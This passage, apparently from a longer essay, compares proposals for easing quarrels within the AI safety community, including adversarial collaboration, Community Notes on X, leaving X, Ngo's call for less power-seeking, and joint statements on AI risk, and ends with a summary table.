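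Nobody has run an adversarial collaboration between groups such as MIRI and the former staff of Open Philanthropy. Such a collaboration could address Bensinger's question of whether Anthropic's public statements convey the danger. He and a defender of Anthropic could agree on a sample of its statements, show them to people who know little about AI, and ask them how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. They could then compare the answers with what Anthropic's leaders say they believe. They would also need a mediator they both trusted, since one of Isch's scholars credited a well-chosen mediator with making the work friendly.

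### Joining X or leaving it

Proposals about X (formerly Twitter) conflict. In 2024, LessWrong members discussed whether more of them should open accounts there to improve the discussion of AI. One member, who thought X makes people think in tweets, strongly advised against using it at all. In *lc's Shortform*, lc doubted that anyone could follow politics on X and "not go a little crazy", because lc had yet to find a user who discusses such subjects and never spreads obvious misinformation.

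One part of the discussion concerned Community Notes, which lets volunteers add corrections and context to other people's posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another both rate it helpful. The main version of its published formula predicts how a user u will rate a note n:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The f terms are positions on a scale of opinion that the software works out from past ratings. When a note pleases only one side, fₙ accounts for its support and iₙ is low. A note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

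Suppose μ is 0.3 and two camps, equally generous in their ratings, sit at +1 and −1 on the scale. If one camp always rates a note helpful and the other never does, the formula gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5, and X doesn't show the note. If 80% of each camp rates a different note helpful, iₙ is 0.5 and fₙ is 0, so X shows it. This example leaves out some of the real system's adjustments, but it shows why a camp can't get its notes accepted by voting as a bloc.

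Community Notes would help if somebody misquoted a safety policy or got the date of a grant wrong. Martin Saveski and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note almost halved a post's later reposts, though much of the spreading was over by the time the note appeared. Notes would not help with "Open-Phil-ish people", because nobody can check a description of an unnamed group. The software also places raters on a scale of opinion, which is based on ratings across X and roughly follows the American left and right. Supporters of MIRI and Anthropic may be close together on that scale, in which case the software would not treat them as disagreeing.

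The format could spread, since YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar systems. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes letting AI models draft notes while people continue to rate them, because the models are becoming good at researching claims and summarising evidence neutrally. That would produce more notes on obscure disputes, if enough people cared to rate them.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues also tested the effects of leaving a platform by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. These users became slightly happier and their political opinions less polarised, but they knew less about the news and did not feel significantly warmer towards the other party. An advocate who left X might likewise think more clearly without liking rival advocates any better. The feed-reordering experiment did make people feel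 slightly warmer towards the other party, but only X can make such a change for everyone.

If only the people who dislike fighting leave the site, it will be left to those who enjoy fighting. Advocates also need to reach the journalists and politicians who use it. One LessWrong member proposed posting finished arguments there and holding the discussion elsewhere. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires people to ignore replies that may damage their reputation.

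### Seeking less control

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) proposes changing the strategies that provoke hostility. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who share their concerns when giving out jobs and grants. He didn't think this was necessarily wrong, since nobody gets much done without some power.

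Outsiders can't see motives, so they watch who gains power and resist them. Ngo's examples of this backlash included criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggles to become fiercer as more people realised how much power they could gain by controlling AI.

He recommended work that looks legitimate because it informs the public or stops anyone from gaining too much power. He also recommended supporting competent decision-makers, even if they aren't yet worried about AI. He later added that the most important lesson might be that people should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. He argued that people with that attitude try to control others who might spoil the plan, and that when this causes a backlash, they become more worried and seek more control.

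His account also describes the suspicions within the field quite well. Alexander thought campaigners were sabotaging every strategy but their own, and campaigners suspect funders of rewarding caution. Each camp may be doing what it thinks necessary, while the others see only that it wants to decide what everyone does.

But the response to his proposal showed how hard it would be for the field to act as one body. In a LessWrong thread about it, Habryka objected that Lightcone and MIRI did not share a power base with the effective altruists and their funders. Ngo called this the narcissism of small differences, comparing Habryka to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim or an atheist that Episcopalians have little in common with Baptists. He suggested judging how different the groups are by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. Habryka answered that the fighting was worse than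 Ngo realised. He said he had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, with little effect, and had also taken steps to get its community to shut down.

That exchange led another participant to say they had underestimated the hostility and would be less inclined to group Lightcone with the rest. The exchange also suggests that advice addressed to "the AI safety community" has no obvious recipient.

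A later reviewer on LessWrong gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will polarise people unless the country changes its electoral system. On this view, advocates can't get the attention they need to pass laws without also causing polarisation. If that is right, more cooperative strategies may still reduce hostility between organisations, but they won't keep AI out of party politics. Public concern about AI has grown without any obvious attempt to follow Ngo's advice, so it is hard to say what difference the advice would have made.

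### Statements that rivals can all sign

Organisations that can't agree on strategy may still agree on a short statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio signed it. It showed officials that people at the top of the field took the risk seriously.

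The sentence did not prevent disputes for long. Less than five months after it came out, Leahy and Gabe published their attack on the supporters of scaling policies. The sentence had gained so many signatures partly because it did not say what to do about the risk, which the signatories disagreed on.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, signed this one too, as did people who agree on little else, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Tegmark noticed that none of the heads of the leading American AI companies had signed, including those who had signed the 2023 statement. The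 demand is close to what MIRI, PauseAI and PauseAI US already campaign for, so the statement united one side of the field without bringing in the other.

Tegmark used the difference between the two lists to argue that the field had split into two camps. The statement also lets people put their position on record in a minute, as Leahy and Gabe had asked. Readers then know where the signatories stand, but a missing signature is much harder to interpret. Yudkowsky refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 because he thought a six-month pause was far too little, not because he was complacent. Others stay off such lists because of an employer's rules, or because they object to one phrase.

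Organisers could reduce this problem by letting people record why they didn't sign, or by publishing several statements of increasing strength. Each person could then sign the strongest one they agreed with, and rivals could see which statements they both supported. Writing several statements would take longer, and journalists would probably report only the strongest.

### The proposals compared

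| Proposal | Stage of the quarrel | Trial so far | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the people meant and quote them | First criticism | Bensinger's case improved when he quoted Amodei | Naming people can expose them to harassment |
| Label a hostile summary as one's own | First criticism | MIRI tells staff to label conjectures | A screenshot can drop the label |
| Criticise actions, not identity | First criticism | Only indirect experiments, with mixed results | People sometimes need to judge whom to trust |
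| Reply to people who promote enmity | Escalation | No well-known success in Critch's form | The reply doesn't address whether the accusation is true |
| Organisations publish only observations | Escalation | Muehlhauser's colleague published a list, and a reader helped to correct it | Choosing what to publish is also a judgement |
| Separate names | After a split | Coefficient Giving changed its name, but "Open Phil" persists | The group that changes loses a known name |
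| Double crux | Underlying disagreement | Workshops, with little independent testing | Most beliefs have many supports |
| Structured dialogue | Underlying disagreement | Yudkowsky and Christiano produced a testable forecast | It takes a long time and has few readers |
| Adversarial collaboration | Underlying disagreement | 22 people, eight weeks, little convergence | It tested forecasts, not accusations |
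| Community Notes | Spread on X | Reduces reposts, untested on these quarrels | It can't correct a vague or hostile description |
| Leave X | Spread on X | A Facebook study found less polarised opinions but no greater warmth | Those who like fighting remain |
| Seek less control | Strategy | No clear trial | Prominent issues may polarise people anyway |
| Joint statements | Strategy | Rivals signed in 2023, but company heads did not in 2025 | Broad wording avoids the dispute, and specific wording loses signatories |
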